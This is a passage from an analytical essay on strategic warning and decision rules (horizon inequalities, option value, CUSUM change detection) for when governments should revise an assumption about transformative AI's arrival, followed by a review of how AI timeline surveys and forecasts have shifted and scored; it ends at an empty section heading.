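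Israel has tried using devil's advocates, people whose job is to argue against the accepted view, more thoroughly than most countries. After the 1973 war, its military intelligence set up a Review Department for this purpose, and since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to the intelligence director. Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 still took Israel by surprise. The attack shows that having such a department is not enough, though it does not prove the department useless, since nobody can count the errors it prevented.

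In 1973 the Israelis who disagreed with the official view included intelligence officers in the navy and the army's Northern Command, as well as the head of the Mossad. The naval and northern officers had not seen the most secret sources and judged from the movements of ships and troops, which may have helped them. But the intelligence leadership did not hear or accept the dissenters' assessments. An official devil's advocate can reach the director, but colleagues may discount his arguments because disagreeing is his job. The 1973 evidence suggests that letting real dissenters reach the decision-maker matters more than appointing a devil's advocate.

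Grabo reports that the most accurate judgments in a crisis often came from a minority within each agency. A footnote recording one agency's dissent will therefore omit those judgments. But she was often in that minority herself, and she gives no figure for how often minorities were wrong.

She makes a better case for a separate warning staff. In a crisis, the number of reports needing attention can rise tenfold, and ordinary analysts have no time to look back over the past few months. In 1962, one group of American analysts worked on the Soviet Union and Berlin while another worked on Latin America. For the most part, neither group saw until after the missile crisis that Soviet expectations about Berlin might be connected to what was happening in Cuba. A staff free of daily reporting would have had a better chance of noticing the possible connection.

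Such a staff may still be ignored. Grabo recalls that analysts using indicators correctly forecast both North Korea's attack and China's intervention. A newcomer to the field remarked that they could not have done a very good job, "because no one believed you". Officials may also suspect a warning staff of raising alarms to justify its existence, although in her experience intelligence agencies were much more often too cautious.

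The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* puts more weight on what happens to the person receiving the warning. Organisations reward "explainable caution" more than early action, and often have not planned a sequence of steps or named someone responsible for taking them. Agreeing on those steps in advance would leave less to argue about when the evidence arrived, though it would not make the evidence clearer.

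### Hindsight and missing successes

Most of these findings come from studying disasters. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* points out that neither the agency's analysts nor their critics keep count of successful warnings, so analysts learn mostly from failures. According to the US Army War College's War Room, prevented attacks are far more common but get less attention.

A study that starts from a surprise attack and works backwards will find plenty of warning signs, but it gives researchers no reason to look for the same signs in quiet years. This makes it hard to tell how useful any particular sign was. Egypt massed troops before it attacked in 1973, but it had also held exercises that were not followed by an attack. Both have to be counted to judge how well troop movements warn of an attack. The evidence therefore supports the claim that leaders had some warnings better than the claim that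 they ignored unmistakable ones.

Dahl's comparison is an improvement, but it has its own selection problem. Some of his cases are terrorist plots, including a failed one against New York soon after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Police can stop only the plots they know about, so the successes are bound to involve precise intelligence. Leaders may also look receptive in those cases because the evidence was so good.

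Sorting cases into successes and failures also loses information. Nikki Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* treats warning as a range from full success to complete failure. Israel's warning in 1973 falls between the two, since its reserves were already mobilising when the attack began.

### Which findings need an enemy?

Warning is difficult partly because attackers hide their plans, deceive the defender, and can change the date of the attack. The defender's own secrecy adds to the difficulty, because people who could interpret a report may not be allowed to see it. Secrecy is partly a problem for AI too, since companies have commercial reasons to hide their progress even if they are not trying to surprise anyone.

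Much of the rest can happen without an enemy, wherever an assumption would be expensive to drop. A finance ministry can ask for more proof because the bill is large, and its officials can soften a warning because they expect the minister to reject it. Australia was slow to respond to Chinese shipbuilding that was in plain view. The mistake in the Concept's trigger can also occur without an enemy. An organisation that has identified one way an event could happen can easily spend years watching for it while another way becomes possible.

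Matching the warning to the decision also helps. Proctor (2024), writing for intelligence agencies, separates exploratory warning, which informs strategy and budgets, from transition warning, which tracks a specific threat closely enough to tell leaders when to carry out a plan. Dynamic warning guides tactical moves within a crisis, and explicit warning means deliberately and persuasively telling someone who has the authority to act. An assumption about the next ten years depends mainly on exploratory and transition warning, which are usually less precise than the kind Dahl found in the successful cases. People who rely on such an assumption have to decide in advance how much imprecise evidence is enough to act on, because once they see the evidence, what they would lose by acting will affect how convincing they find it.

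## Calculating when to keep, review or drop an assumption

Arithmetic can help an organisation decide in advance how much evidence would justify keeping, reviewing or dropping an assumption. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has simple models for working out how far ahead an assumption needs to extend, when to start preparing, and when to wait for better information. Statistics can help distinguish a real change from noise. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, in arbitrary units of cost, and are not estimates of when transformative AI will arrive.

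### How long the horizon has to be

Suppose a ministry reviews its assumption every January, and in January 2027 it leaves a preparation for another year. Its next chance to change its mind is January 2028. If it drops the assumption then, the money takes two years to arrive and the work takes another four, so the ministry is ready in January 2034, seven years after it chose to wait. "No transformative AI within $N$ years" therefore justifies waiting only if

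$$N \ge L + D + R,$$

where $L$ is the lead time, $D$ the response delay and $R$ the interval between reviews. Here that is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

Britain reviewed the 1928 version of the Ten Year Rule every year, and its response delay turned out to be two to four years. Subtracting both from the ten-year horizon left enough time for lead times of five to seven years. The services expected some tasks in the Far East to take at least ten years, which would have required a horizon of at least 13 to 15 years.

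The inequality also helps show which delay is worth reducing. Moving from yearly to quarterly reviews saves nine months, while getting a budget approved in advance could save most of the two years. But the inequality doesn't give a probability below which a ministry can ignore an event inside the horizon.

### When to start preparing

Suppose a preparation takes four years. If the ministry starts in January 2027, the preparation is ready in January 2031. If the ministry starts a year later, it is ready in January 2032. The delay matters only if the event happens in 2031, because both starts are too late for an earlier event and early enough for a later one.

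Write $p$ for the probability that it does, $B$ for the loss that the preparation would avoid, and $c$ for what the ministry saves by waiting a year, such as a year's running costs. Starting now is better if

$$pB > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > c/B.$$

With $c$ = 1 and $B$ = 100, the threshold is 1%. Weather forecasters use the same rule. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) explains it with an outdoor event, which the organiser should cancel if the chance of bad weather exceeds the cost of cancelling divided by the loss from going ahead in the rain.

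The rule does not use the median date. Suppose that, if the event has not happened yet, it has a 3% chance of happening each year. It then takes almost 23 years for the total chance to reach 50%, but the chance that it happens in the fifth year is 2.7%. A ministry that expects the event around 2049 should still start in January 2027, because 2.7% is above 1%.

If $B$ were only 20, the threshold would be 5% and the ministry should wait. It would get the same answer every year, because the yearly chance never changes. A rolling assumption is reasonable in that case, as long as the ministry keeps checking that the chance is not rising.

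The table compares two invented forecasts. The event is expected soon in one and late in the other. Each preparation has $c$ = 1 and $B$ = 100.

| Time needed to get ready | Year that matters | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2028 | 10%, start | 0.5%, wait |
| 4 years | 2031 | 3%, start | 1.5%, start |
| 10 years | 2037 | 0.5%, wait | 4%, start |

People who disagree completely about the date can agree to start the four-year preparation. The ten-year project makes sense only to someone who expects the event late, because on the early forecast the event will probably happen before the project is finished. A high chance of an event in 2028 is a reason to do whatever takes a year or less, but it does not strengthen the case for slower work. Sarma and colleagues take a similar view of the shortest credible AI timelines. Many of the preparations they describe might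 not mature in time, which they see as a reason to start immediately and put quick actions first.

The rule treats a preparation as useless until it is finished, but a half-trained inspectorate is better than none, which favours starting earlier. It gives the event a single date and the same cost in every year, and it leaves out interest. It compares only two starting dates, so planners have to compare several if the yearly chances rise and fall. It also assumes that the ministry will learn nothing during the year it waits.

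### The value of waiting

Suppose the ministry can spend 30, which it cannot recover, on a building that would avoid a loss of 100 if the event comes. The chance of the event is 40%, so building now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 on average. Now suppose the ministry will know for certain within a year whether the event is coming, and a building started then would still be ready in time. If it waits, it spends the 30 only if the event is coming, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (100 − 30) = 28 on average.

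Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this effect in environmental decisions, and Dixit and Pindyck did so for business investment in a book of 1994. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes both in the same form. If $X$ is the net gain from building (70 if the event comes and −30 if it doesn't), the value of being able to wait is

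$$E[\max(X, 0)] - \max(E[X], 0),$$

where $E$ means the average over what might happen. The first term comes from choosing after the facts are known and the second from choosing now. Here it is 28 − 10 = 18, and it can never be negative.

Fisher stresses that waiting is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something and can still choose afterwards. A ministry that restates its assumption every January without a serious review gets none of the 18, because it never makes the later choice.

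Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs and the benefits lost without it can both be impossible to recover. Let $h$ be the chance that a building started next year will be too late. Waiting is then worth 28 − 40$h$, which is less than the 10 from building now if $h$ is above 45%. An irreversible cost therefore has to be compared with the possible losses from delay before it can justify waiting.

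The value of waiting is also easy to overstate. If $h$ is 30%, waiting is worth 16 and building now is worth 10, so waiting is better by 6, and the ministry's decision depends on that difference. The whole 16 comes from the new information, because a late start would not be worth making without it. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes these two measures. The 16 is Arrow and Fisher's, the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, and the 6 is Dixit and Pindyck's, the net value of waiting.

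A small first step can be better than either building or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), about companies adopting AI, compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. From a pilot, a company learns things about its own operations that it would not learn by waiting, and it can still make the larger decision later. Suppose $h$ is 60%, so waiting is worth 4 and building now 10. If the ministry spends 3 on a site and a few trained staff, and this cuts $h$ to 20%, the plan is worth 0.4 × (80 − 30) − 3 = 17. This is a hedging action in Dewar and colleagues' sense, and it is worth more than building now because the ministry may never need the building.

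### Waiting for a better forecast

Often nothing becomes certain within a year, and the ministry only gets a somewhat better forecast while the preparation gets more expensive. Jewson and colleagues extend their weather rule to this case. Let $c_1$ be the cost of acting now, $c_2$ the higher cost of acting after the next forecast, and $B$ the loss from doing nothing if the event comes. Let $q$ be the chance that the next forecast will be bad enough to make the ministry act, and $r$ the chance that the event comes even though the forecast was not that bad. Acting now is better if

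$$c_1 < q\,c_2 + (1-q)\,r\,B.$$

Suppose acting costs 20 now and 40 next year, the loss is 100, and today's forecast is 30%. Next year's forecast has a one-in-four chance of being 75% and will otherwise be 15%. Waiting costs 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 0.15 × 100 = 21.25 on average, so the ministry should act now. If next year's forecast will instead be 90% or 10%, with the same odds, waiting costs 17.5 on average and the ministry should wait. Today's forecast is the same in both cases, so a planner also needs to know how much sharper next year's will be.

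Weather services can use years of past errors to estimate how much a forecast is likely to change. Jewson and colleagues show that for a well-calibrated forecast, the variance of the change from one forecast to the next equals the reduction in error variance. If a ministry's estimate of an arrival date has a typical error of ten years, and it expects this to fall to eight by next year, it should expect the estimate to move by about six years, since 10² − 8² = 6². A large change therefore doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was careless. On real temperature forecasts, the method led to better decisions overall than three simpler rules, though one of them beat it for some settings. Anyone applying the method to AI would have to guess the figures that meteorologists can measure.

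The same trade-off appears in climate economics. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. AI may change quickly while people learn about it slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

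*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing despite the uncertainty, and compares this to buying home insurance before there is smoke under the kitchen door. The comparison works for preparations that, like insurance, cost little relative to the loss they guard against, and the paper says that much of what it recommends would waste little if it proved unnecessary. An expensive building still requires a calculation of whether its expected benefit justifies its cost.

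The prospect of a late warning may be a reason to spend more now rather than save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a donor who wants advanced AI to go well and does not know when it will arrive. In one version, the donor gets a "fire alarm" shortly before it arrives and can spend 10% of the money in the last six months. This raised the model's measure of success by 36%, but it also raised the best level of early spending, perhaps because late money achieves more when there is earlier research to build on. The result depends on the chosen inputs, including a success curve that is steep only in the middle.

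### What a single warning sign justifies

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 5% chance that its assumption has stopped being safe. It then receives a signal from an indicator that gives one 80% of the time if the assumption is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is still safe.

In 1,000 such situations, the assumption would be unsafe in 50, and 40 of those would produce a signal. It would be safe in the other 950, and 95 of those would also produce a signal. So 40 of the 135 signals would be correct, and a signal raises the chance that the assumption is unsafe from 5% to about 30%. The signal is good evidence, but it is still probably a false alarm.

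The ministry's best choice at 30% depends on the costs. Suppose cancelling the assumption costs 40, because it commits the ministry to expensive preparations, and keeping an unsafe one costs 100. A review costs 6 and establishes whether the assumption is safe.

| Choice | Average cost at 5% | Average cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the assumption | 5 | 30 |
| Cancel it at once | 40 | 40 |
| Review it, then cancel if unsafe | 8 | 18 |

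Keeping the assumption is the cheapest option before the signal, but afterwards a review is cheapest and immediate cancellation is the most expensive. With these costs, a review is worth holding at any probability between 10% and 85%. Below 10%, it isn't worth its cost of 6. Above 85%, the ministry should skip the review because it is very likely to cancel anyway.

An indicator can therefore be good enough to trigger a review but not good enough to trigger cancellation. The gap between the two thresholds shrinks if the review can't settle the question, or if it takes so long that the preparations become late. If cancelling cost 5, less than the review, the ministry should cancel when it gets the signal, without a review.

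A second, independent signal would raise the 30% to 77%, and a third to 96%. But two tests of the same AI model on similar tasks may both be wrong for the same reason, and then the second adds very little.

### Adding up weak signals

Most indicators produce a stream of readings, and the ministry needs a rule for when they add up to a change. One of the oldest is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page invented for this kind of problem. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. Each reading gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that reading is after a change than before it. The test keeps a running total that can never fall below zero:

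$$W_n = \max(W_{n-1} + \text{score}_n,\ 0).$$

While nothing has changed, the scores are negative on average and the total stays near zero. After a change they are positive on average and the total climbs. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a set threshold.

For the 80% and 10% indicator, a signal scores log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 and a quiet reading scores log(0.2/0.9) = −1.50. If the ministry will accept about one false alarm in 100 readings, the usual threshold is log(100) = 4.61. A run of readings might look like this:

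| Reading | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | −1.50 | 0 |
| Signal | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Quiet | −1.50 | 0.58 |
| Signal | 2.08 | 2.66 |
| Signal | 2.08 | 4.74, alarm |

When the total starts at zero, it takes at least three signals to raise the alarm, and three in a row always raise it. The total can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't increase the evidence needed to raise the alarm later. An organisation that cites twenty years of peace as a reason to ignore this year's evidence is making the mistake this limit prevents.

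A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the average of noisy data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change after 60 readings. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it sets off a false alarm long before the change.

The average delay is roughly the natural logarithm of the interval between false alarms, divided by the average score per reading after the change. For the ministry, that is 4.61 / 1.36, or about 3.4 readings. Working through the possible sequences of readings gives nearly four, because the formula is accurate only for high thresholds. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 readings would add only about 1.7 readings to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the interval.

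The horizon inequality should include this delay. With one reading a year, detection takes about four years instead of the one year the ministry allowed for a review, so the horizon has to be 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 years. With quarterly readings of the same quality, detection takes about one year and a seven-year horizon is enough again, but false alarms occur about every 25 years instead of every 100. However, quarterly readings are often less informative than yearly ones because less happens in a quarter.

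No test has the shortest detection delay for every possible date of change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how he minimised the worst-case delay instead and proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible result when false alarms are rare. The proof assumes that the change is sudden and that the behaviour of the readings before and after it is known. AI indicators rise all the time, so a ministry would have to define normal progress and test for a departure from it. If that baseline is wrong, the false-alarm rate will be wrong too.

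### What false alarms cost

If reviews are inexpensive, many false alarms are acceptable, but people may stop listening. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the weather rule to Aesop's fable. Sending out six villagers for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and losing three sheep costs $600, so the boy should shout if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after far fewer false alarms than that.

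In their model, people become less willing to respond as false alarms become more common, so the best threshold for issuing a warning can be far above the ratio of cost to loss. In one case, the best threshold is about 30% when the ratio is 1%, and using it cuts average costs by more than half. But the benefit is small when people are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, which may be closer to the situation with AI. They also say that the effect of false alarms on people's responses is poorly understood.

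They prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs. A ministry could likewise announce "we now put this at 30% and are reviewing it" instead of sounding an alarm. If the event doesn't happen, that doesn't make a 30% estimate false, though across many such estimates the events should happen about 30% of the time.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

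All of these rules need a probability, and for transformative AI people may disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. They can still agree on some decisions by comparing each preparation's threshold with the range of credible estimates. Suppose those estimates run from 0.2% to 5%. Everyone should agree to start a preparation with a threshold of 0.1% and to wait on one with a threshold of 10%. The decision depends on whose forecast is right only when the threshold falls inside the range. Sarma and colleagues similarly prioritize investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, and ask decision-makers to say openly when a policy depends on a particular timeline.

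*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) is about finding a rule that works even when a regulator doesn't know what a company knows. In the model, a company can scale a technology up but never back down. It learns about the dangers both by scaling up and by waiting. It either suffers less than society if the technology is harmful or gains more if it is good. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on how fast the company may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives, gives the best worst-case result. If the company goes slower than the cap, its caution also benefits society.

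This means the regulator doesn't need to know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. But the regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, and a different starting probability would give a different cap, so the proof doesn't settle the argument over AI risk.

### When the loss is enormous

If $B$ is a million instead of 100, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.0001%, and almost any preparation passes. Sarma and colleagues' warning about appeals to catastrophe applies here. Limiting $B$ to the loss that the preparation itself would prevent partly addresses this. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of a million and a new office would lower its chance by one in 100,000, then $B$ is 10 and the threshold is 10%. The decision then depends on how much the office would help, which is hard to estimate but is at least the right thing to argue about. Budgets are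 also finite, so a ministry with ten preparations that all pass has to rank them by what each unit of spending achieves.

The losses can also be enormous on both sides. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that very advanced AI might prevent most of those deaths. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if such an AI went well. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%, since 0.03 × 1,400 is about 40.

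That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years and on counting only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. The calculation still shows why a huge loss on one side isn't enough to decide the question. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is longest if that research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is extremely slow, waiting achieves little.

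### When preparing brings the danger closer

Some preparations also speed up what they are meant to guard against. A government that builds a large computing centre so that its own experts can study advanced AI may help someone to develop it sooner. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in the chance that the event comes before the preparation is ready, and $K$ the cost of facing it unprepared. Starting now is better only if

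$$pB > c + \Delta K.$$

With $p$ = 3%, $B$ = 100 and $c$ = 1, the ministry should start, because $pB$ = 3 is more than $c$. If starting adds half a percentage point to the chance of an early event, and $K$ is 500, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 0.005 × 500 = 3.5, and the ministry should not start. A small side effect can reverse the answer because the added probability is multiplied by the whole loss, $K$, while $p$ is multiplied only by $B$, the part of the loss that preparation prevents.

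Even announcing that an assumption no longer holds could have this effect. Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasts influence the investment and research they predict, and that a shared forecast can become a target. A ministry can often avoid the problem by splitting the preparation into parts. Training inspectors or drafting emergency laws does little to advance AI, so those parts can start under the ordinary rule, while the computing centre has to meet the stricter one.

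## How forecasts of advanced AI have moved and scored

To apply these rules to AI, a ministry needs to know how likely the event is in each coming year. The available estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, models of AI progress, and panels of experts and practised forecasters. Whether they can support an assumption of $N$ years depends on how much they change from year to year and how accurate they have been so far.

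### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts. Katja Grace led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which had 352 respondents, or 21% of the researchers contacted. The 2022 survey had 738, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two.

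All three surveys asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

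It is hard to tell what the researchers had learned in that year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also compares their answers on 32 specific tasks. The expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. So the 13-year jump came mainly from a change in their general sense of where AI was heading.

The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Half the respondents estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, such as 20 years ahead, and the other half estimated the year by which the chance would reach certain levels, such as 50%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's. AI Impacts doesn't know which is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. Even the first group's 34 years is less than the 2022 survey's combined estimate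 of 37 years, so wording alone doesn't explain the move towards earlier dates.

Researchers' dates have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 and compares a small panel's answers with those in the 2016 survey. The panel's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

The newest survey in the AI Impacts series, from December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The median in 2023 was about 2050, so researchers seem to have become slightly more cautious on this question during 2024, or the sample was different.

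Other forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP regularly questions experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its dates, like those of the surveys, depend heavily on the milestone:

| Milestone | Who answered | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2030 |
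| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Superforecasters gave dates of 2028 and 2047 for the two LEAP milestones, both earlier than the experts' dates. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Two ministries that each consulted one expert could therefore get very different answers.

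Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at Anthropic, the AI company where the survey originated. The staff know more about unreleased models, but people who expect fast progress are also more likely to take a job there.

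### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, revises its forecasts every few months and explains why. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Todd points out that the scenario represented a mode, the most likely course of events, rather than a median. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely year for an event and still think it will probably happen later, for instance by giving 2027 a 20% chance and spreading the other 80% thinly over the following decades.

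The group also uses several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It resembles the "superhuman coder" in the group's earlier work. A Superhuman AI Researcher would let a company do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

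| Published | Milestone | Kind of forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median from the model | 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median from a new model | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Authors' own medians | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Authors' own medians | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
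| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | More likely than not, according to every author | During 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the 2025 shift to later forecast dates mainly to better modeling of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. Revisions to the model changed the forecasters' views more than all the new evidence since April had.

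In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their dates forward again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had been late 2029, and Eli Lifland's early 2032. New models were still on the fast trend in task time horizons that began in 2024, so both shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change was a judgement, and another forecaster could have used Opus 4.6 and kept the estimate at three years.

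Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried a simpler method in August. Let $u$ be how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and suppose that $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months. If $u$ is 2 today and an Automated Coder corresponds to 20, the time left is

$$d \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 4.25\,d.$$

With Kokotajlo's five months for $d$, that is 21 months, or May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, even after a correction for one unusually strong model. That would bring the date forward six months, to November 2027. The date is therefore sensitive to modest disagreements about $d$, which depends largely on what employees believe about their own productivity.

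The largest revision came three months later. METR, after studying Anthropic from inside, estimated that the company was making progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of one before 2029. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

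The model had assigned a 4% probability to an outcome that then seemed to happen, so either the model or the measurement was wrong. The measurement is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model was at fault, though they could not establish why. One of their new estimates keeps only the simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, which give a median of February 2027 for the researcher milestone. That estimate relies on the few runs that were least likely under the model. Several simpler extrapolations avoid this weakness and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

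### Forecasts that have come due

Sarma and colleagues complained early in 2026 that the field had no resolved forecasts to check its calibration against. Forecasts about AGI still haven't resolved, but many shorter-range ones have, and most of those were too low.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% (median of 421 forecasters) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
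| 80% task time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion (the 421) | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem in 2025 | 2% (the 421) | About 0.6% |

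FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd's forecast, which he made as a member of LEAP, was higher than most. He also expected a score of 97% in 2030, and AI came close to that more than three years early. The experts answered the question on the task time horizon between 20 April and 11 May, when the record stood at 1.5 hours. METR's figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that record before the survey closed.

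The 421 forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that their median survey forecast for 2025 was close on most of the five tests. The exception was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected a score of 62% and AI reached 82%. The group was unusually confident about AI, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. But those with later dates scored about as well as those with earlier ones, which is possible because someone can expect AI to do very well on next year's tests and still doubt that the tests measure what matters.

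An older tournament gave a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, along with some short-range questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred, and experts 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underrate all technology. Their accuracy on the short-range questions was not clearly related to their views on long-term risk.

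The biggest miss was on the Millennium Prize question. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey and 28 years before its median date of 2054, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A median leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so one early result can't prove it wrong. But even Todd, who follows AI closely, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The LEAP experts came closer than the researchers, with a 60% chance by 2040, although Murphy and colleagues' question also counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI.

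Todd finds that only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised within six months took six to 18 months. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion at that time.

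Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. For the next three, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%, which would be noticeable but far smaller than the changes in an industrial revolution.

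One reason may be that benchmark tasks are tidier than the work people do in their jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on their organisation's everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65% on average, in the same autumn that AI reached 94% on FrontierMath.

These misses may all have the same cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one because he could not tell which would last. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too low on mathematics, coding and revenue together. So the scores are good evidence that forecasters were slow to accept the faster trend, but weaker evidence that they will be too slow again, especially since many have now revised their views.

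### Doubts about the November forecasts

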